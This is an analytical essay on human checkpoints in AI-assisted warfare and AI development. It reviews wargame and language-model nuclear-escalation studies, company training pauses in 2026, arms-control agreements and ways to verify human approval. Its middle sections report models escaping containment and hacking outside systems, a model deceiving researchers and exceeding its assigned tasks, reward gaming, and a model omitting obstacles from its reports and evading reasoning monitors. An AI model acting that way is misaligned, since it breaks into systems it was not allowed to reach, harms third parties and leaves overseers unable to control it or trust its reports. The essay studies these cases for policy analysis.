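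Players in the RAND game could set how autonomous their systems were, so the human role varied. But they changed the settings during the conflict to show resolve, much as Schelling's driver in a game of chicken throws away the steering wheel. A player who expected a fight might have chosen more autonomy, in which case the setting would not have caused the fighting. Researchers would have to assign the settings at random to separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of players' expectations.

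For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues modified a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. This also changes the human's role, but the researchers focused on how well the vehicles fought, not whether the conflict escalated.

In two games CSIS ran in 2023, 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, had to respond to attacks on an ally. CSIS randomly chose which players received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival used AI. The two groups behaved alike in most respects, but in the third round, after large conventional attacks, players without the estimate hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons.

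The games had only 29 players, and only one of several comparisons showed a significant difference, so the evidence is weak. The organisers had also scripted the rival to escalate whatever the players did, so the games could show whether people choose restraint but not whether restraint calms a crisis. Many wargames have similar problems. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, notes that researchers usually run them only a few times, with many uncontrolled variables, and that the games give players a strong bias towards action.

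Other games have compared people with machines. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a December 2023 game in which a human team and an AI team responded separately to the same crisis over Taiwan, with the institute's staff playing China. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a crisis between the United States and China. The experts' and models' choices matched on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or just state what a team would do.

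Neither study tests a human checkpoint, because no person approved or rejected a machine's decisions. A person might hold back a machine that is more aggressive than they are, but the evidence on automation bias gives reason to doubt that they would do so reliably. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) warns that human decision-makers might come to carry out a model's proposals with minimal deliberation. In the paper's simulation, most models escalated conflicts between invented nations, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases with nuclear weapons. All these models are now out of date.

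### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three more recent models in charge of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time what to announce and what to do, from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was also a small chance that an accident would replace a side's choice with a more violent one, and only that side would know it was an accident.

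The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents one game for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war. In both of GPT-5.2's games, an accident turned a less extreme choice into all-out war.

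Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. After one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. If the deadline explains much of the difference, a human checkpoint could help by postponing it, but a pause that only used up the remaining time might make escalation more likely.

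The games also suggest that a side can lose if it alone shows restraint. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would hold back and then did, and it lost all four games against the other models. Payne thinks its opponents escalated because they expected it not to retaliate. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns, whereas Claude's game against itself ended after seven and Gemini's after nine. There was only one such game per model, but the results fit the view that a checkpoint works better when both sides have one.

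Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. But no people played this game, so we don't know what they would have done under the same rules. People in a wargame can also be reckless, since nobody dies if they lose.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 151 written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) but also the most likely to recommend using a nuclear weapon (1.9%). These differences make it hard to accept the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, that military AI systems "consistently" recommend more aggressive actions than human strategists.

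Jensen and colleagues asked the models every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. This inconsistency matters even if governments keep their promises to leave nuclear decisions to people, because models may still help prepare the options those people consider. An official who asks once could mistake one of several possible answers for the only one the model would give, and could discover the mistake by asking again.

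Like Payne's games, the benchmark involves no people, so it can't test a human checkpoint. None of these wargames ran a proper test, which would repeat the same crisis many times and randomly vary whether neither side, one side or both needed a person to approve each escalation. The test would measure how far the conflict escalated and how many of the machine's mistakes people caught.

### Approving targets

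In recent wars, software has proposed targets for people to approve. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that human control becomes harder to maintain as fighting speeds up, and that military competition creates pressure to skimp on testing and oversight. An officer who must decide on 200 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has 144 seconds for each. If the software doubles its output and the army adds no officers, that falls to 72 seconds.

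More time would help the officer notice that a target is a civilian home, which could save the people inside. It would do less to limit the war, because an officer who approves one target at a time usually has no say in how the enemy will respond or how many targets the army attacks. Other people set that policy before the list reaches the officer.

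## Have AI companies used human decisions to slow their own development?

The leaders of an AI company can stop its work, whereas an officer who approves single targets can't change the policy behind them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training and testing. These pauses are the most direct evidence of how people in a real race use the power to refuse, although most of that evidence comes from the companies' own accounts.

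### Where people can stop the process

People in an AI company can halt development at four main points:

- when they set research priorities, including which projects to drop
- when they start or restart a training run
- when they let their own staff and systems use a model
- when they release it to customers

Starting a large training run is a key decision because it commits a great deal of computing power, and every product built on the model depends on it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released on 3 September, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

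A model can do damage before its release, which is the step outsiders mostly notice. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI traced the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally, so a checkpoint at release would have come too late to prevent it.

Companies can also set checkpoints for their internal use of a model. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes letting a few staff use a model trained for long tasks, then pausing their access when the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught.

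Training is harder to control because a run continues by default once somebody has started it, so the people supervising it are on the loop. After the July incident, OpenAI introduced a rule that brings them closer to acting as a checkpoint, which it set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

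### How much happens between these decisions

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this measures running time, not productivity. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still counts as a full day.

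Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude "leads", and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Anthropic and OpenAI each measured themselves, and their figures can't be compared because OpenAI counts hours and Anthropic classifies work by who leads it.

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Some of its data fit this claim. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. But a recommendation to drop a project takes far fewer words than the code for one, so a small share of the text could have a large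 influence. In Anthropic's trial with analysts, people made the final recommendation, but an agent had steered most of the choices behind it.

People who decide whether to release a model rely on evidence that models increasingly help produce. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments. OpenAI adds that this may look like ordinary work.

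### The pauses of 2026

| Work that stopped | What prompted it | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in in July | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
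| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model exceeded its authority in internal tests | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Claude models broke into real systems during tests | Brief for its own tests, unstated for outside ones | Both were running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | The same incidents | Several weeks for most | Some were still paused on 31 August |

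Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. OpenAI paused this training while it isolated its training systems more securely and extended its monitoring, but it continued smaller-scale training and testing. A second concern arose on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without a person guiding it. OpenAI restricted work on the model further and told the US government that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

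In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity but judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. The large run that OpenAI had held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, which is why GPT-6 Astra could come out only six days after the run restarted.

The safeguards failed again less than three weeks after that release. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model in training found a gap in the filter that should have kept it off the internet. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If this was the most serious kind of alert, staff had only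 half an hour under OpenAI's August rule to rule out a real breach or stop the run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the upgrades the company made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed these flaws before training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also barred the models from the internet.

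Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

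OpenAI decided at the release checkpoint not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation in public, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026). A model that oversteps its instructions is also a worse product, so the company may have had a commercial reason to hold it back.

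The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, only two and a half to seven weeks later than an October release would have. The Polish site GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that OpenAI extended GPT-6.2 to paying ChatGPT users the following week.

It's unclear how much safer the replacement is. According to the safety report excerpts on thezvi, the replacement performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its reasoning. These results don't compare it with the cancelled model, so they don't show what the cancellation achieved.

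Anthropic's pauses began after its rival OpenAI revealed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone had left internet access open in a contractor's test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

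In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside groups and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier training environments (the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning). During the pause, it built software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. The environments still paused at the end of August needed a manual review or a newer version of that software.

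The companies' announcements attribute these decisions to the company as a whole and name no individuals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who stopped the work had to overrule colleagues who wanted to continue, or whether anyone would have been personally to blame for continuing.

### What happened to the race

OpenAI's data show how a company can pause one model without slowing down much overall. In the reinforcement learning work it analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

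These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total. If the total was 100 units before the restrictions, Astra's use fell from about 25 units to 10 and other use rose from about 75 to 87 or 88, so the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers had found other uses for the chips. The figures cover one week and don't measure progress, and work on a weaker model may be less valuable or less dangerous. Still, if a checkpoint restricts only one model, the company can keep going by working on another.

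OpenAI also kept releasing models. By Gangwar's dates, it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in late September, while training was paused. It published a safety report for another model, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 26 October, four weeks after news of the cancellation.

There is also no clear sign that OpenAI and Anthropic waited for each other. Anthropic paused training in response to its own incidents, although its pauses overlapped with OpenAI's and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presents the two as parallel. Some of Anthropic's training environments were still paused three days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Over the same period, Anthropic's main line of models for customers moved from Fable 5 in August to Fable 5.2 by November.

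OpenAI's disclosure affected Anthropic more clearly than OpenAI's pause did. The disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar failures in July, before OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused any training. Anthropic then had reason to stop work it might otherwise have continued. A company can apparently make a competitor more careful by revealing a danger they share, even if neither promises to match the other's restraint.

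Nobody can say how much faster the race would have gone without the pauses, because there was no comparable group of companies that had the same incidents and didn't pause. The companies also hadn't published full release schedules, and Axios noted in August that the planned date for Astra was unclear. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart. If the 11-day pause delayed the second release by the full 11 days, the gap would have been 64 days without it. A difference of that size could easily arise for ordinary technical reasons.

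The permanent precautions may slow development more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, for as long as the monitoring continues. It also says that the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rival without these precautions could put the same resources into its next model.

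### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling increasingly powerful models, once committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

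The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the argument, because in it a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. But the danger in the model is highest when competitors are level, and Anthropic's condition lets it continue in that situation. If its rivals adopted the same condition, none of them would have to pause in a close race. The race was close by November, when, according to thezvi, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly level on a capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

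The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The case against Anthropic's decision is that a promise to stop matters most when it is hard to keep, and that withdrawing it gives rivals less reason to expect restraint. If the race is a stag hunt, that could be enough to make them drop their own precautions. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, however, Anthropic would lose its position by being the only company to make such a promise, and its rivals would be no more careful.

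Transformer's headline proved premature, since both companies voluntarily paused some work within six months. But those pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of the companies' work, whereas the old promise would have applied for as long as the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic says its pauses put safety before speed in its own decisions, but it thinks pacing the whole field requires coordination between industry and government.

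### Did anyone stop before the damage?

OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's summer pauses all came after a model had already escaped. People had the authority to stop these systems earlier but used it only after an incident. Anthropic paused only after someone else's incident, because its own had gone unnoticed since the spring.

In other cases, people at OpenAI acted on warnings. They delayed Astra on preliminary evidence and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, before any customer had used it. But these decisions came soon after the Hugging Face attack, and the company might have been less cautious if the attack hadn't happened.

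Anthropic had made some decisions of this kind earlier. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards instead of doing its tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them, and found problems in more than 10%. Around the same time it announced that it wouldn't release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. None of these decisions followed a publicly known break-in. But Anthropic described the first two only in August, while explaining what it had done about the incidents, and it had an interest in showing that it had been careful.

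People seem to have used the release checkpoint more readily than their power to interrupt training. A release can't happen until somebody approves it, and that person normally has test results to review. In training, someone has to notice a problem and then interrupt expensive work. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which left those environments in training longer than they should have been.

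Good test results can also give false reassurance. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe, so someone who relied on them would have had little reason to refuse. It has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, including a cybersecurity exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, but says the most worrying behaviour is still hard to identify before release.

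## Can rivals agree to keep human checkpoints and verify that they are real?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their 2026 pauses separately, and neither could count on its rivals to wait. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of stopping alone. In the earlier two-firm game, such a rule would mean that either both firms keep their checkpoints or both remove them, and both firms prefer the first outcome.

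An agreement to keep human checkpoints works only if each firm believes the other is obeying it. In a prisoner's dilemma, where a firm still gains by cheating unnoticed, the firms also need a way to check on each other. Governments and companies have made many promises about human control, but most of these promises include no way to verify them.

### Nuclear weapons

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to a transcript at the American Presidency Project. China's official summary of the meeting also included this point,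 Dawn reported.

The statement isn't a treaty, and neither side offered a way to verify it. It is also narrow, because a president who approves a launch on a machine's recommendation would still be making the decision, even if software had chosen which warnings and options to present. In Anthropic's trial with analysts, the agent had most of its influence at these earlier stages.

The United Nations General Assembly went further in December 2025. In resolution 80/23, it demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*). These systems carry warnings to leaders and orders back to the forces, so the demand covers much more than the final decision. In the preamble, the Assembly expressed concern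 that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which isn't among the nine, must have abstained. Despite the word "demands", such a resolution isn't legally binding.

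The United States therefore voted against a text about human control a year after its president had affirmed the principle. The vote doesn't prove that it wants machines to launch missiles. Because early warning already relies heavily on automation, a government may accept a rule about the launch decision but reject one that covers every computer leading up to it. India also prefers a rule limited to the launch decision. In October 2026 its delegate told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

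However, American opposition extends beyond nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes a US complaint that a separate resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime". That resolution, which passed 167 to 5, arranged informal discussions in Geneva.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine of those states boycotted the conference. The parties have renounced nuclear weapons, so they have no launch decisions of their own to keep under human control.

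### Autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law already requires armed forces using autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. But no treaty specifically requires a person to approve an attack. Countries have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

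In 2026 the talks seemed to be approaching a decision:

- At its 2025 session, the UN General Assembly had asked the convention's members to finish a set of elements for an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".
- On 4 September 2026, the members' expert group adopted its report by consensus. A United Nations transcript records that the group had agreed on the elements "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be legally binding.
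- In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiations.
- In November, the convention's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which could have started those negotiations.

Brazil and six other countries proposed a move towards rules on autonomous weapons at UN talks. Around 100 countries supported it, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The talks take place under a convention that has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

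On 21 November the conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an agreement within two years. The expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. In *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year".

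Even a binding treaty might not require a checkpoint before each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes a debate in early 2026 in which one delegation wanted to ban systems that don't allow "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Two countries could sign a treaty with that wording and still place their checkpoints differently. One might consider it enough for a commander to choose an area, a time limit and a type of target before switching the weapon on, while the other might want a person to approve each target.

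### Laws and promises about AI

The European Union has a binding rule in Article 14 of its AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

Most of the article puts a person on the loop, but it requires a checkpoint in one case. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

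Every company that sells a high-risk system in the EU has the same duty, so a careful company shouldn't lose European customers to a careless one. But the act excludes military systems and most research before a product reaches the market, so it doesn't cover the military race or the race to develop AI. The EU has also postponed the duty, which was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

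A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed "red lines" for AI development at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

The Beijing statement is not binding, and it does not specify how much improvement one approval can cover. Suppose a manager approves a training run in January, and agents then make 500 changes to the next model. The company could cite the manager's approval, but a critic could object that nobody approved the changes. This ambiguity matters more as Anthropic and OpenAI hand more of their research to agents.

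In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

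On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Altman's pledge resembles the earlier example in which one firm publicly promises to do whatever its rival does. But the two companies promised to let evaluators in, which a company can do without slowing down. Both kept releasing new models that autumn. The evaluators may still matter, because any later agreement on pace would need someone to check it.

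### What an inspector would have to establish

Suppose two AI companies agree that a senior employee must approve every large training run before it starts. An inspector who wants to know whether one of them is keeping the agreement has to establish six things:

1. The company's software includes a step that waits for approval.
2. The computers actually run that software, and not a different version from the one the inspector saw.
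3. Nobody can start a run another way, for example with an administrator's password or at a second site.
4. The approval comes from a person, not from a script that uses the person's account.
5. That person has the time, information and authority to refuse.
6. All this remains true after the inspector leaves.

Mathematical proof might help rivals verify checkpoints. *Engineering the future*, an online chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes formally proving that a program has some property, such as that a person can shut it down. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk. The chapter says such proofs are possible today for quite short programs and simple properties. But a proof about one program can't show whether that program is the one running, or whether the person who clicks "approve" has read what they are approving.

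Older arms control agreements covered things that are easier to see than a human checkpoint. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived near a missile factory in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived near one in Utah. They could check any vehicle leaving either factory that was large enough to carry a banned missile. A human approval step has no physical size to check, and a company can remove it by changing a line of code.

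The same difficulty arises with weapons. A drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner might switch modes with a software update. Anews observes that public information doesn't always establish how much people were involved in particular attacks. A military could let inspectors examine its software, but that could show a rival how to disable its weapons.

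### What could be checked?

No single method covers all six points, but each can provide some evidence.

| What to check | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Who approved each recorded action, and how long they took | Actions missing from the log, and approvals by a script |
| Enforced delays | That the process waited | Whether anyone used the time to think |
| Two-person authorisation | That one person, or one stolen password, couldn't release the action | Two people who both defer to the same machine or manager |
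| Computing use | That a large training run is probably under way | Who approved it, and smaller or hidden runs |
| Resident inspectors | How staff work, and whether managers respect a refusal | Secret sites, and anything the host keeps from them |

Inspecting logs takes little work because an inspector can check a sample of the entries. Suppose a company takes 1,000 actions that need approval in a month and skips the approval for 20 of them. An inspector who checks 100 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20. In the earlier game with a fine of 4 units, a much lower chance of discovery, 25%, was enough to deter cheating. But if the company leaves those 20 actions out of the log, the inspector has no chance of finding them there, even by reading every entry.

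A company can make its log harder to alter by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before. Anyone who later changes an old entry also has to change every entry after it, and an inspector who kept a copy of a recent fingerprint would see that it no longer matches. The fingerprints don't reveal actions that nobody recorded. To find those, the inspector needs a second source, such as a meter on the building's electricity supply. If the log lists ten large training runs and the meter readings suggest twelve, two runs are unexplained.

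A rival can sometimes observe a delay from outside. If two states agree to wait at least ten minutes before each military response, each can time the other's responses with its own sensors, and a response after 30 seconds is clear evidence of a breach. But that evidence arrives only after the fast response, which may be too late in a crisis. Timing also can't show whether a person made the decision. A machine could wait ten minutes and then respond automatically, just as the futures exchange automatically resumed trading after a five-second pause during the flash crash.

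Nuclear forces have long used two-person authorisation. In American missile launch centres, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one officer to reach both. This guards against a rogue or confused individual, but less well against a shared mistake. If two reviewers always follow the same model, the second adds no independent check. An agreement could deal with that by giving the second key to an outsider. A company might conceivably accept this for its largest training runs, but a state would hardly let a rival veto the use of its weapons.

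Large training runs are easier to detect than most decisions because they need so many chips. But a company's total computing use can be misleading. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, its other models took up most of the computing this freed, so an inspector who saw only the total would probably not have noticed the restriction. Knowing which model was using each chip would have let the inspector see it clearly, but would also have revealed a good deal about the company's research.

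The remaining method is to put people on site, such as the embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal. They could ask an employee why an approval took two seconds, attend meetings where managers discuss a launch, or find out what happened to the last person who withheld approval. Of the methods discussed, only this one is a good way to investigate the fifth point on the inspector's list.

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on it for access and may come to sympathise with its staff. If the company can dismiss them or edit their reports, a rival has little reason to trust those reports. Evaluators can also miss what the company has missed. Anthropic didn't know for months that its models had broken into real systems, so an evaluator who relied on the company's reports wouldn't have known either. Evaluators also can't see what happens in a building that nobody has declared.

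Combining several methods would make verification harder to defeat. A company that wanted to start a secret training run would have to keep it out of the log, explain its electricity use and hide it from the inspectors. The same combination would work poorly for a decision that uses little computing and takes a few seconds, such as whether a drone attacks. Verification is therefore most promising for large, rare and slow decisions, such as starting a big training run.

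### If rivals can verify this, why not agree on more?

A sceptic could object that human checkpoints are an odd thing to negotiate over, because rivals who trust inspectors enough to let them watch approvals could use the same inspectors to enforce a limit on the systems themselves. Such a limit would protect the rivals even if the people at the checkpoints approved everything.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments bar AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence that matches or exceeds the best human abilities. Developers would have to report how much computing they use, and governments would set hard caps on computing for training and operation. Security features in the chips, like those built into phones, would help enforce the caps. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for harm, so victims wouldn't have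 to prove negligence. The most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone could build or use them.

He argues that this is practical because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. An inspector enforcing a cap has to establish how many chips there are and how much they compute, but not whether a reviewer was paying attention. The cap on operation is also meant to stop AI from working too quickly, which would reduce the speed lost by waiting for a person.

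However, a ban is stricter and requires competitors to give up more. In the earlier game, cheating on a checkpoint gains 1 unit, so a fine of 4 units deters it if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If cheating on a ban gains 3 units, the same fine deters it only if that chance is above 75%.

This favours the checkpoint only if inspectors detect both kinds of cheating about equally well. If they catch 20% of skipped approvals but 80% of forbidden training runs, the ban holds and the checkpoint rule fails. Nobody has measured these detection rates, and they probably differ between AI companies and armies.

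A modest rule requiring human checkpoints may be easier for rivals to agree on first than a ban on the most powerful kinds of AI. Each side keeps its systems, gives up only some speed, and can withdraw if the other cheats. Rivals also don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, as they probably would before accepting a ban. Inspectors could start small, for example by counting large training runs, so that both sides learn whether inspections leak secrets before they have much at stake.

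The record gives this reply some support. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on human control over nuclear use, while Aguirre himself thinks his plan lacks political and social will. But that agreement may have been easy because neither president wanted a machine to make the decision anyway, in which case they gave up almost nothing and little changed. The talks on autonomous weapons, where human control would require countries to give something up, have lasted more than a decade without producing a binding rule.

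An early, modest agreement could also do harm if governments used it as a reason to delay stronger measures. That isn't inevitable, and human checkpoints and limits on computing can support each other. For the AI that would remain legal under his plan, Aguirre wants people to be "deeply and centrally involved", without delegating important decisions to the machine. A limit on computing would be easier to inspect than those people's decisions, and it could also give them more time to decide.
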